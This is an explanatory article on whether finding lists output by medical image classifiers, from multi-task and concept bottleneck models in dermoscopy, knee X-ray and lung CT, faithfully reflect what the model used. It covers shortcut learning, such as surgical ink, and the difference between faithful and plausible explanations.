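# Lists of findings as explanations of medical image classifiers, and whether they show what the model used

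## Clinical checklists, image classifiers and what makes an explanation faithful

Some computer models that diagnose disease from medical images output both a diagnosis, such as "melanoma", and a list of supporting findings, such as "atypical pigment network, irregular streaks". Research papers usually call each item in the list a concept or an attribute. The items come from vocabularies that doctors use among themselves, so a doctor can read the list without training in machine learning. The list may not give the reason for the diagnosis, although a doctor will naturally assume that it does. It can describe the image correctly even when the model based its diagnosis on something else in the photograph.

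### The seven-point checklist

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, and an early melanoma can look much like a harmless mole, or naevus. Dermatologists examine moles with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows structures just below the surface. The 1998 seven-point checklist turns that examination into a score. *Seven Point Checklist*, by De Rosa, Russo and colleagues, reports that the checklist's designers tested seven criteria on 342 lesions, 117 of them melanomas and 225 atypical naevi. They assigned points by odds ratio, a measure of how strongly a criterion's presence indicates melanoma. Criteria with an odds ratio above 5 are classed as major and score 2 points each, while the others are minor and score 1.

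The three major criteria are an atypical pigment network (an uneven mesh of brown lines), a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish patch) and an atypical vascular pattern. The four minor criteria are irregular streaks, irregular dots or globules, irregular blotches, and regression structures, which are white scar-like areas or bluish pepper-like granules. The total therefore runs from 0 to 10, and a score of 3 or more marks a lesion as suspicious. On the original lesions, that rule flagged 95% of the melanomas (its sensitivity) and did not flag 75% of the naevi (its specificity). De Rosa and colleagues describe the threshold as one major criterion plus one minor, though three minor criteria also reach it.

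Some dermatologists use a threshold of 1, so that any single criterion is enough. Coppola, Lee and Guan, in *Interpreting mechanisms of prediction for skin cancer diagnosis using multi-task learning*, give 1 and 3 as the prominent values. Argenziano (2011), in *Seven-point checklist of dermoscopy revisited*, compared the standard threshold with a lower one. Eight experienced dermatologists viewed images of 100 excised melanomas, 100 excised naevi and 100 naevi under monitoring. The standard threshold flagged 77.9% of the melanomas for excision, and the lower one flagged 87.8%. But the share of monitored naevi not flagged fell from 85.6% to 74.5% with the lower threshold. Both sensitivities are below the 95% reported in 1998, perhaps because the early tests relied mainly on clear-cut melanomas.

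In an invented example, a dermatologist examines a brown mole on the shoulder. Its pigment network is regular (0 points), it has no veil (0) and its vessels are unremarkable (0). Streaks run out from one side only, which makes them irregular (1), and globules of uneven size are clustered at the same edge (1). She finds no blotches and no regression, so the total is 2. The checklist recommends excision at a threshold of 1 but not at a threshold of 3. Had she judged the network atypical, the total would have been 4, and the checklist would have recommended excision at either threshold. Real cases can also score between the two thresholds. De Rosa and colleagues show an early melanoma whose only finding was regression structures, worth a single point.

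Anyone who has the seven answers can redo the sum. If the dermatologist decided by the checklist, her answers are the whole reason for her verdict, and changing one changes the total by a known amount. But she may instead have judged the pattern of the lesion as a whole, as dermatologists also do. Argenziano's readers identified 82% of the melanomas this way. If she filled in the checklist after such a judgement, it contains findings that fit her verdict, but they may not be what led her to it.

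Other fields have comparable vocabularies. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, based on bony spurs, narrowing of the joint space, hardening of the bone and deformity of the bone ends. They rate lung nodules (small rounded spots on a CT scan) on properties such as margin, lobulation, calcification and spiculation, meaning spikes radiating from the edge. In breast imaging, the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS lexicon defines terms for the shape, margin and density of a mass and for the form and distribution of calcifications.

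### How a classifier learns, and why its features have no names

An image classifier normally starts with no checklist at all. The usual recipe in dermoscopy, as *CAMEO* (2026) describes it, takes a convolutional neural network that has already learned to sort everyday photographs and trains it further to predict a diagnostic label from a single dermoscopic image. To the network an image is a grid of numbers. A layer of small filters passes over the grid, and each filter gives a high number wherever the pixels match its pattern. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, and so on. At the end stands a row of numbers, h₁ to hₙ, often a thousand or more, and the score for melanoma is a weighted sum of them:

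score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

where b is a constant. A last step converts the scores for all the possible diagnoses into probabilities. During training, the computer compares these probabilities with the correct label, calculates for every filter and weight which small change would have reduced the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next images.

Like the checklist, the formula multiplies properties by weights and adds them up. But people chose and named the checklist's properties, whereas training produced h₁ to hₙ by keeping whatever lowered the error. A training label such as "melanoma" doesn't indicate where in the image the evidence lies. One of these numbers may respond to a mixture of colour, edge and lighting, while a single clinical finding may be spread across hundreds of them. Coppola and colleagues write of "thousands or millions of parameters" without a clear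 meaning for people. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues write that even the developers of medical image software cannot interpret it.

Training can also teach a classifier to use shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) also calls them spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. *CAMEO* names three that recur in dermoscopy, which are rulers, the tone of the surrounding skin, and the dark corners left by a dermatoscope, whose shape differs between devices and so reveals the clinic. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*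 (2025) adds the make of an MRI scanner and the chest drains visible in X-rays of patients who have already been treated. It also cites evidence that models can predict a patient's race from images in which experts see no trace of it; no clinical vocabulary has an item for such a cue.

Surgical ink allows an unusually clean test of what a classifier uses, because a doctor can add it without altering the lesion. Dermatologists often mark a mole before they cut it out, so ink may be more common in pictures of melanomas. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers photographed 107 benign naevi and 23 melanomas without ink and again with violet ink on the skin. The network correctly classified 90 of the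 naevi as benign without ink but only 49 with it, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the marked pictures down to the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%, higher than in the unmarked photographs. Cropping removed surrounding skin as well as ink, so that gain may have more than one cause.

Ink was therefore a decision feature of this network, meaning a property of the image that changes the model's diagnosis when altered. A correlation alone would not have established this. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, imagine a pneumonia model that responds to cloudy areas in the lungs and ignores the marker in the corner of the X-ray. If a hospital tests the model on its own images, and the marker happens to accompany pneumonia in them, the marker will correlate with the model's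 output. An audit based on correlation will then report the marker as important, although erasing it would not change the output.

The same researchers found that ink affected a newer type of model, which takes both images and text. When they added blue and purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin, the model gave "malignant" a higher probability. This happened for darker skin whether or not the prompt contained worked examples, but for lighter skin only when it contained none. A model's decision features can thus differ between patient groups and even between prompts.

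### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model's output depended on, and plausible if an expert finds it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers working on language software repeatedly confused the two, and that this was dangerous. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing in it prompts the judge to doubt it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

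Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with answers that people have supplied, because this measures what the model ought to have done. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar warning against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the task. The two most obvious checks on medical lists therefore cannot show whether the diagnosis depended on the listed findings. Dermatologists who find a list sensible are judging its plausibility, and high agreement between a model's items and expert labels shows that the items are accurate.

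An explanation probably cannot be completely faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which the explanation does not match the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. For example, a list of seven items could in principle explain a classifier's behaviour well on most moles but poorly on moles with ink.

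### Justifying an answer and reporting how it came about

A few years earlier, the computer vision researchers Hendricks, Akata and colleagues drew a related distinction in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016). Introspection explanations describe how a model determined its output, while justification explanations describe how the visible evidence fits that output. In their example of a water bird, "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection, and "because it has red eyes" is justification. They built the second kind because they thought it might be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

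The system's training does not guarantee that its sentences are faithful. The text generator received image features and the classifier's predicted species, and it learned from people's descriptions of bird photographs. It received an extra reward when a separate program could identify the species from the sentence alone. This training favours sentences about features that are visible in the picture and typical of the species, but it never checks whether the classifier would have given a different answer if the eye had been brown.

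In *Attentive Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) kept the distinction between deciding and justifying by building a model with two attention maps, one for its answer and one for its written explanation. Each map shows how heavily the model weighted each region of the image. For a picture of a skier, the answer map centred on the skis and legs, while the explanation map covered other evidence mentioned in the sentence. The researchers concluded that a model need not use the same evidence to decide and to justify. The example is more suggestive than conclusive, because researchers dispute whether attention maps show what an output depended on.

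*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), the later version of that work, no longer spells out the distinction and uses the term "post-hoc justifications". It also shows that the explanation follows the answer even when the answer is wrong. A model that had wrongly classified an activity as vacuuming highlighted a vacuum-like object and wrote a sentence to match.

Such justifications can still be useful. Park and colleagues asked people to guess whether the model had answered correctly, on a set where half the answers were right. For questions about images, people guessed correctly 57.5% of the time without explanations and 70% with them. For recognising activities, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 80.5%. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people will do better in such tests if explanations merely look better when the model is right, even if the explanations bear no relation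 to how the model works. Explanations can therefore help people judge whether an answer is right without showing how the model reached it, and a hospital would need to know which of these benefits it was getting.

### Two kinds of error

An item in a list can be false of the image, as when the model outputs "irregular streaks" for a mole that has none. An item can also be true of the image but have played no part in the diagnosis. Suppose the mole on the shoulder has a dot of violet ink on it, and the model outputs "melanoma: irregular streaks, irregular globules", both of which are present. If the model would also diagnose melanoma for a smooth, even mole with the same dot, and would call this mole benign without the dot, then the list names two real findings but omits the decision feature, which is the ink.

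A dermatologist can check whether a listed finding is present by looking at the skin, but this doesn't show whether the model used it. A finding can also be absent from the skin and still affect the diagnosis. For example, if a model calculates its diagnosis from the findings it lists, a blue-white veil that it wrongly detects can raise the melanoma score. The list is then wrong about the patient, but it accurately reports what the model used.

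How far a list is open to the second error depends first on how the model produces it.

| Where the list comes from | How it works | Does the diagnosis depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the diagnosis | A multi-task model: a network with shared layers and separate outputs for the diagnosis and for each item | No; both depend on the shared layers |
| Before the diagnosis | A concept bottleneck model: a network that predicts the items and computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone | Yes, through the items' numerical scores |
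| Fitted afterwards | A second procedure that matches named items to the internal features of a finished classifier | No |
| Written as text | A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in free text | Nothing in the design guarantees it |

Researchers often call some of these explanations "post-hoc", which can mean that they come after the model's training or after its output. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for methods that explain a model after its training, as opposed to models that are interpretable by design. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2022) makes much the same division for medical imaging. Park and colleagues applied the word to sentences that their model generates after its answer, although for the activity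 images they trained the answering and explaining parts together.

Here, an explanation is post-hoc if the diagnosis does not depend on it, whether the model produces it alongside the diagnosis or afterwards. The multi-task list is therefore post-hoc, even though the network learned its items and its diagnosis at the same time. The concept bottleneck list is not post-hoc, but that alone does not make it faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other, and Moreau and colleagues point out that an item's score can carry information beyond the finding it is named after.

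## Models that output the list and the diagnosis side by side

A multi-task model is trained to predict the findings and the diagnosis together from the same images, so its training set needs expert labels for both. The standard dataset of this kind in dermatology is Derm7pt, which Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues (2018) used in *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets* and released to other researchers.

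### How the training works

Derm7pt contains 1,011 cases from an atlas that dermatologists have used for teaching. Each case has a dermoscopic image, usually an ordinary photograph, a few facts about the patient, and one label each for the diagnosis and the seven checklist criteria. In his thesis, *Diagnosing Skin Lesions from Images with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Kawahara merged rare labels, which left five possible diagnoses (naevus, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, seborrhoeic keratosis and miscellaneous) and two or three values for each criterion. The pigment network, for example, can be absent, typical or atypical. He used 413 cases for training, 203 for choosing settings and 395 for testing.

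The shared layers turn an image into a row of numbers, as in an ordinary classifier, and eight outputs read that row, each with its own weights. During training, the computer compares every output with the matching label and adds up the errors:

total error = diagnosis error + λ₁ × (error on item 1) + … + λ₇ × (error on item 7)

Each error is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The factors λ₁ to λ₇ set how much each item counts relative to the diagnosis. Kawahara counted all eight errors equally, but gave rare labels more weight within each error. Training adjusts the network to lower the total error. An output's own weights change only in response to that output's error, while the shared layers change in response to all eight.

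The final version of Kawahara's network gave the right diagnosis in 74.2% of test cases, while always answering "naevus" would have scored 55.4%. Its accuracy on the items ranged from 60.0% for dots and globules to 87.1% for the blue-white veil. Some of these figures overstate the network's ability. It scored 79.7% on blood vessels, but always answering "absent" would have scored 79.2%. It detected only 13.3% of the irregular vessels, so a reader learns very little about the mole when irregular vessels are missing from the list.

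Adding a finding to the list takes few extra parameters. Narayanan (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, trained a small network to rate lung nodules on CT scans for malignancy, spiculation and lobulation. The shared layers reduce each scan to 64 numbers, and each rating is a different weighted sum of them. Spiculation and lobulation together added 130 parameters to a network that already had 69,729.

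### Explanations as training labels

In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues at IBM (2018) apply the same idea to explanations in general. They compare it to training a new loan officer. A supervisor shows the officer sample applications with the right decision and the reason for it, such as "insufficient salary", and the officer eventually gives decisions and reasons of her own. Each training example for a TED model likewise contains an input, a decision and an explanation. In the simplest version, each combination of decision and explanation becomes a single label, which any standard classifier can learn.

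One test used 4,520 positions in noughts and crosses, each labelled by simple rules with the best move and one of four reasons for it: to win, to block, to threaten, or to take an empty square. A network trained to output both got both right 96.3% of the time. Its move accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 96.5% without training on the reasons. But a network can learn to output "block" for the right positions without detecting a threat to block.

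Hind and colleagues write that their method "does not attempt to probe the reasoning process of a model" and aims instead to replicate the reasoning of a human expert. They list as an advantage that a company can supply such explanations without exposing how its algorithm works.

A follow-up by Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, included skin images. Its "explanations" were 47 groups of similar-looking lesions, sorted by a person without expert training, and each group belonged to exactly one of three diagnoses. But the multi-task version produced the group and the diagnosis from separate outputs, so the network could place a mole in a melanoma group and label it benign.

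Explanations can also be sentences, as in *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks* (Spinks and Moens, 2019), which used chest X-rays and their reports. The network converts an X-ray into a row of numbers, from which a text generator produces one word at a time. The first word is always the diagnosis, either "normal" or "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), followed by the justification, for example "heart size slightly elevated". Because the generator chooses each word based on the earlier ones, the justification depends on the diagnosis, not the other way round.

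Three clinicians rated how well the evidence explained the diagnosis, on a scale from 1 to 4. This system averaged 2.39, and heat maps that highlight parts of the image averaged 1.31. The system also showed the clinicians a generated X-ray of the nearest alternative diagnosis, so the text may not account for the whole difference. The clinicians judged how plausible the explanations were, which does not show whether the explanations were faithful to what the model used.

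### Why the list and the diagnosis can come apart

No term in the total error compares the list with the diagnosis. Each output has to match its own label, and the model can use any feature that achieves this.

A deliberately tiny network shows the consequence. Suppose that its shared layers produce only two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if there is violet ink in the picture and 0 if there is none. The second, h₂, is 1 if the mole has irregular streaks and 0 otherwise. The two outputs are:

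melanoma score = 6h₁ − 3

streaks score = 6h₂ − 3

If dermatologists had inked nearly all the melanomas in the training set and hardly any of the naevi, both errors would be small, so training would barely change either formula. A mole with ink and irregular streaks scores 3 on both formulas, a probability of about 95%. Without the ink, the probability of melanoma falls to about 5%, while the probability of "irregular streaks" stays at about 95%. If the ink remains but the streaks are regular, "irregular streaks" disappears from the list and the diagnosis stays the same.

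Real networks have far more shared numbers, and the findings and the diagnosis probably both use many of them. A multi-task list may therefore happen to be faithful, but the training does not require it to be.

Correcting an item in the list does not change the diagnosis. Suppose a dermatologist sees that the streaks are regular and changes that item from 95% to 0. The melanoma score stays the same because its formula does not include the item. In any network with this design, intervening on an item (changing its value inside the model) will never affect the diagnosis, however accurate the items are. To learn whether streaks matter to such a network, a researcher has to change the image or the shared features.

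Information can also flow from the diagnosis to the list, so that an item reflects the likely diagnosis more than anything visible in the skin. Irregular findings and melanoma tend to occur together, and a network can use this. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Perspective for Multi-modal Multi-label Skin Lesion Classification*, trained one version of their Derm7pt model on patient records alone. It was right about streaks in 71.75% of cases and about the pigment network in 59.44%. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 65.1% and 39.5%. The paper's example records include the doctor's decision to excise or monitor the lesion, which could be a strong hint.

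Zhang and colleagues deliberately use such correlations in their full model. One layer mixes the features for the diagnosis and the seven items before the final outputs, and adding it raised the average accuracy from 76.14% to 77.27%. The items are more accurate as a result, but less independent of each other and of the diagnosis. A doctor who counts them as seven separate observations in favour of melanoma may be counting some of the same evidence several times.

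### Two verdicts on the same mole

A Derm7pt network outputs both the seven checklist items and a diagnosis, so anyone can apply the checklist to those items and see whether the result matches the diagnosis. Coppola and colleagues did this for the 395 test images, 101 of which showed melanomas. They used the lower threshold, at which a single point is enough for a positive result.

| Source of the verdict | Melanomas flagged (of 101) | Other lesions flagged (of 294) |
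|---|---|---|
| The network's direct diagnosis | 25 | 13 |
| Checklist applied to the network's items | 90 | 186 |
| Checklist applied to the experts' labels | 100 | 173 |

These totals are enough to calculate the minimum number of conflicts between the two verdicts. Even if the 25 melanomas that the network diagnosed directly were all among the 90 that the checklist flagged, the verdicts differed on the other 65. By the same reasoning, they differed on at least 186 − 13 = 173 of the other lesions. That makes at least 238 conflicts in 395 images, or 60%. The maximum is 286, if the two sets of flagged lesions overlapped as little as possible.

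Much of this conflict comes from the checklist rather than the network. At a threshold of 1, the rule flags any lesion with at least one irregular feature, and many lesions other than melanomas have one. Even when applied to the experts' own labels, the rule gave 173 false alarms and missed one melanoma, so a network that got every checklist item and diagnosis right would still have produced 174 conflicts. The melanomas are more informative, because such a network would have produced only one conflict among them and this one produced at least 65. In each of those cases, the network listed at least one suspicious finding but gave a diagnosis other than melanoma.

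The network was also weak. Coppola and colleagues trained it from scratch on 413 images and report that it overfitted, which means it learned the training images too closely and did worse on new ones. It chose the correct diagnosis out of five in 45.8% of cases, fewer than if it had always answered "naevus". Kawahara's network was better, and he reports results at both thresholds. The number of conflicts depends heavily on the threshold, as his percentages imply at least 190 at a threshold of 1 but only 41 at a threshold of 3.

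A conflict between the diagnosis and the list proves that the network did not reach its diagnosis by applying this rule to these items, but not what it used instead. The diagnosis could depend on the same seven findings in another combination, perhaps requiring both an atypical pigment network and a veil, or it could depend on ink. Agreement would be no more conclusive, since the diagnosis and the list in the tiny network above agree whenever ink and streaks occur together.

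### What learnable gates show

Coppola and colleagues designed their network so that people could inspect which tasks exchange features. Each of the eight tasks has its own stack of layers. At four points, the network pools the features from all the stacks and passes them back to each task through a set of gates. Each gate multiplies one incoming feature by a number between 0 and 1, so 0 blocks the feature and 1 lets it through unchanged. A task's own features always pass. Training adjusts the gates together with the other weights.

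The sharing fraction summarises the result. For the features that task t receives from task i, it is the average of the gate values:

sharing fraction = (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_C) / C

where C is the number of features that task i offers and each α is one gate. A fraction of 100% would mean that task t receives everything task i has to offer.

At the last set of gates in the main network, the diagnosis drew more from the other tasks than any item on the list did, and the three major criteria were among its important sources. One would hope to see this if the diagnosis relied on the findings. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers reduced the five diagnoses to melanoma and non-melanoma. In a version with half as many filters, the diagnosis took 73% of the streaks features and none from the blue-white veil, although its accuracy was slightly higher than in the main network. Coppola and colleagues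 suggest that this version may have used the diagnosis to predict the pigment network, the reverse of what a dermatologist would do.

A gate's value doesn't show how much a feature affects the diagnosis, because the next layer may give a feature from an open gate a weight near zero, or one from a nearly closed gate a large weight. The names of the stacks are also approximate. The "streaks" stack contains whatever helped to predict the streaks label, which might include ink or hair, along with features that arrived from other stacks through earlier gates. The gates also have the same values for every image, so they can't explain the diagnosis of a particular mole.

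Coppola and colleagues trained a new network with all the gates between tasks shut. Its average accuracy on the items was 51.4%, compared with 61.3% for the main network, and its diagnostic accuracy was 44.3%, compared with 45.8%. Sharing features seems to have helped the network learn, especially the items. But a network trained without shared features can find substitutes for them, so the comparison does not establish what the original diagnosis depended on. A causal test would take the original trained network, replace the features arriving from the streaks stack, and record how often the diagnosis changed.

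### The case for the design, and recent systems

The loose connection between list and diagnosis lets the diagnosis draw on anything useful in the image, including signs that no item covers. The checklist can only separate melanoma from everything else, while Kawahara's network also recognises basal cell carcinoma. Even for melanoma alone, the network's direct diagnosis did better than its checklist items. Given one melanoma and one other lesion at random, the direct score ranked the melanoma higher 86.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the checklist total. But Kawahara found the two about equally good at settings that catch nearly all melanomas.

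Learning to predict the items may also improve the shared features. Medical training sets are small, and eight labels per image contain more information than one. Shared layers that must also help detect streaks can't detect only ink, although the diagnosis output can still depend on the ink.

The evidence that learning to output the list improves the diagnosis is mixed. Codella and colleagues' network diagnosed 70.45% of the test images correctly when trained without explanations. They also trained it with explanations, using nine values of λ, the weight on the explanation error. It did better at one value, reaching 71.45%, a gain of six images in 600, and worse at the other eight. Narayanan compared two networks with identical shared layers, one of which also learned spiculation and lobulation. That network scored 0.558 for ranking malignant nodules above benign ones, and the other scored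 0.552, where 0.5 is chance. Both scores were too close to chance for the comparison to settle much, and the benefit might be larger in a network that had learned the main task properly.

Developers continue to build systems that report criteria next to a diagnosis. *MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) combines a skin classifier with automatic extraction of the ABCDE criteria, another dermatological checklist, which starts with asymmetry, border and colour. Its diagnostic accuracy was 85.61% on a collection of 25,331 images, but this figure does not measure whether the criteria influenced the diagnoses.

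*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that predicts both a probability of cancer and a BI-RADS grade, the radiologist's standard category of suspicion. It marks a case for another look when the two disagree. The system was developed and tested on data from 9,941 patients. The probability and the grade are side-by-side outputs, but descriptions of the lesion, such as "indistinct" for its margin, enter the network together with the image and affect the diagnosis. In one malignant case, removing "indistinct" lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.744.

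The reliability of such a warning depends on the accuracy of both the grade and the probability. The system's first choice of grade matched the radiologists' grade 28.5% of the time on average, though most of the errors fell in neighbouring categories. A disagreement between the grade and the probability may therefore only mean that the grade is wrong.

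## Models that compute the diagnosis from the list

A concept bottleneck model computes its diagnosis from the items alone. One network, g, turns the image x into a score for each item, and a second function, f, turns those scores into the diagnosis:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

For a knee X-ray, c might contain ten numbers that rate bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and similar findings, and y would be the severity grade. Because f computes the grade from these numbers, correcting one of them can change the grade, unlike in a multi-task network, where a correction leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

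By 2009, researchers had built models of this kind to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave a simple method for building it. They shrank one layer of an ordinary image network, the bottleneck, to one number per item, then added an error term that penalised differences between each number and the experts' label for that item.

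### Three ways to train the two halves

Each training example consists of an image, the experts' item labels and the correct diagnosis. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

In independent training, the network g learns to predict the experts' items from images, and f separately learns to predict the diagnosis from the experts' items. The trained f is something like the rule a radiologist would apply to a correctly completed form. In use, though, f receives g's scores, which contain errors that were not in f's training data.

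Sequential training first trains g in the same way, then trains f on g's scores instead of the experts' labels. This lets f adapt to g's weaknesses, for instance by giving little weight to an item that g predicts badly. But g's training still doesn't use the diagnosis.

Joint training adjusts both halves at once to minimise a single sum:

total error = diagnosis error of f(g(x)) + λ × (sum of the item errors)

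This looks like the multi-task formula, except that the diagnosis error now reaches g through the item scores. Training can therefore move a score away from the experts' label if that improves the diagnosis, and a larger λ penalizes this more. The model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer whose numbers have no fixed meaning when λ is near 0, and it behaves like a sequential model when λ is very large.

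### Grading knees through ten items

The main medical test used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study. The dataset had 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, each for one knee at one visit. The models first predicted ten items, which covered bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) at different places in the knee. They then predicted the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Koh and colleagues measured grading error as root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance from the radiologists' grade, on a scale from 0 to 3.

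| Model | What the grade was learned from | Grading error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | The experts' items | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | The model's item scores | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | The model's item scores, which adapt to the grade | 0.418 |
| Standard network | The image, without items | 0.441 |
| Multi-task network | Shared layers that also predict the items | 0.425 |

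The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here. If anything, the sequential and joint models graded slightly better than the standard network, and the sequential model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. The multi-task network was close behind, so accuracy alone gave little reason to prefer a bottleneck to a multi-task design. Knee grading also suits a bottleneck, because radiologists assign the grade from these same findings.

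### Correcting a bone spur

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that f is a weighted sum of three items, each rated from 0 to 3:

grade = 0.3 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × bone spur + 0.2 × sclerosis

For one X-ray, g outputs 1 for narrowing, 2 for bone spur and 0.5 for sclerosis, which gives a grade of 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an artefact and changes its score to 0. The computer runs f again with the other two scores unchanged, and the grade falls to 1.

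Koh and colleagues simulated such interventions by replacing the model's scores with radiologists' recorded ratings. They corrected the items in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten items reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, and for most items the "true" value was a single reader's opinion.

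How well corrections worked depended on how the model was trained and on the form of f. With all ten items corrected, the independent model graded best because its f had learned from experts' ratings. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 graded slightly worse after correction than before. Its scores had drifted away from the findings they were named after, so the experts' ratings were the wrong inputs for f. Corrections also helped less when f was a plain weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

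An intervention shows what the model depends on, which may differ from what causes the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies severe arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could make the predicted grade more accurate, although reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

### What the design guarantees

Two images with the same item scores receive the same diagnosis. Anything else in an image, such as a ruler or violet ink, can affect the diagnosis only by changing a score.

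This can reveal a shortcut. If ink beside a harmless mole raises the score for "irregular streaks", the list will include streaks that a dermatologist can see are absent and remove. But if the mole does have irregular streaks, the ink might raise that score from 0.6 to 0.9. The list would then look the same with or without the ink, but the melanoma score would be higher with it. The guarantee applies to the scores, and a list that shows only "present" or "absent" omits some of the information in them. Researchers call this extra information "leakage".

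Predicting items first may also make a model less dependent on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of scene during training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck model. Background was a poor guide to wing colour because black wings occur in many species and so appeared against many backgrounds. Predicting items first might help less with surgical ink, because ink probably accompanies irregular streaks as well as melanoma.

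The structure of these models does not ensure that a score measures the finding it is named after. Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, predicted the malignancy of lung nodules from eight radiological items and the nodule's size. In the better of their two versions, the scores accounted for 24% of the variation in radiologists' ratings of subtlety (how hard the nodule is to spot) and 17% for spiculation. The figure was near zero for calcification, roundness and internal structure. A user can still change the predicted risk by editing the "calcification" score, even though that score contains almost no information about calcium in the nodule.

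An accurate diagnosis does not show that the items are accurate. Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, trained bottleneck models on breast masses in mammograms, with item labels for 0% to 20% of the patients. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.819 on average for ranking malignant masses above benign ones but only 0.585, not far above chance, for its items. The diagnosis depended on the numbers in the bottleneck, as the design requires, but those numbers were poor measurements of shape and margin. *ReCAP* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that consult one item at a time, which can reach the correct diagnosis from items they have predicted wrongly.

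The diagnosis may also depend heavily on some items and hardly at all on others. When Tushar and colleagues raised one score at a time from low to high, the predicted risk of cancer rose by up to 0.07 on average for lobulation but barely changed for roundness, margin or calcification. A faithful list would therefore need to include each item's contribution, which is easy to calculate when f is a weighted sum.

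### How recent medical systems use the items

Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, keep strictly to the design. Their model examines a single CT slice of a lung nodule and predicts six items: spiculation, margin, sphericity, lobulation, subtlety and texture. The probability of malignancy is a logistic function of those six probabilities:

P(malignant) = σ(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

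where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Tested on 764 nodules from 348 patients, the model ranked a malignant nodule above a benign one 84.25% of the time. Its items were weaker, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the radiologists' ratings.

Correcting this model's list did not always improve its diagnoses. Replacing five items with the radiologists' ratings, in random order, raised the ranking score to about 0.893, but replacing the sixth lowered it to 0.890. In one of the five test groups, the model's own scores gave better diagnoses than the radiologists' ratings did. Parveen and Zia suggest that leakage or an unusual set of ratings may have caused this, but could not tell which. The "correct" diagnosis in this dataset is an average of radiologists' suspicions, so a perfect score would mean agreement with those radiologists rather than with a biopsy.

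*Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for grading knee X-rays. Separate networks measure joint-space narrowing, bone spurs and sclerosis, and together produce a list of 50 numbers. Another network computes the final grade from both the list and the X-ray itself, so the grade can depend on information that isn't in the list.

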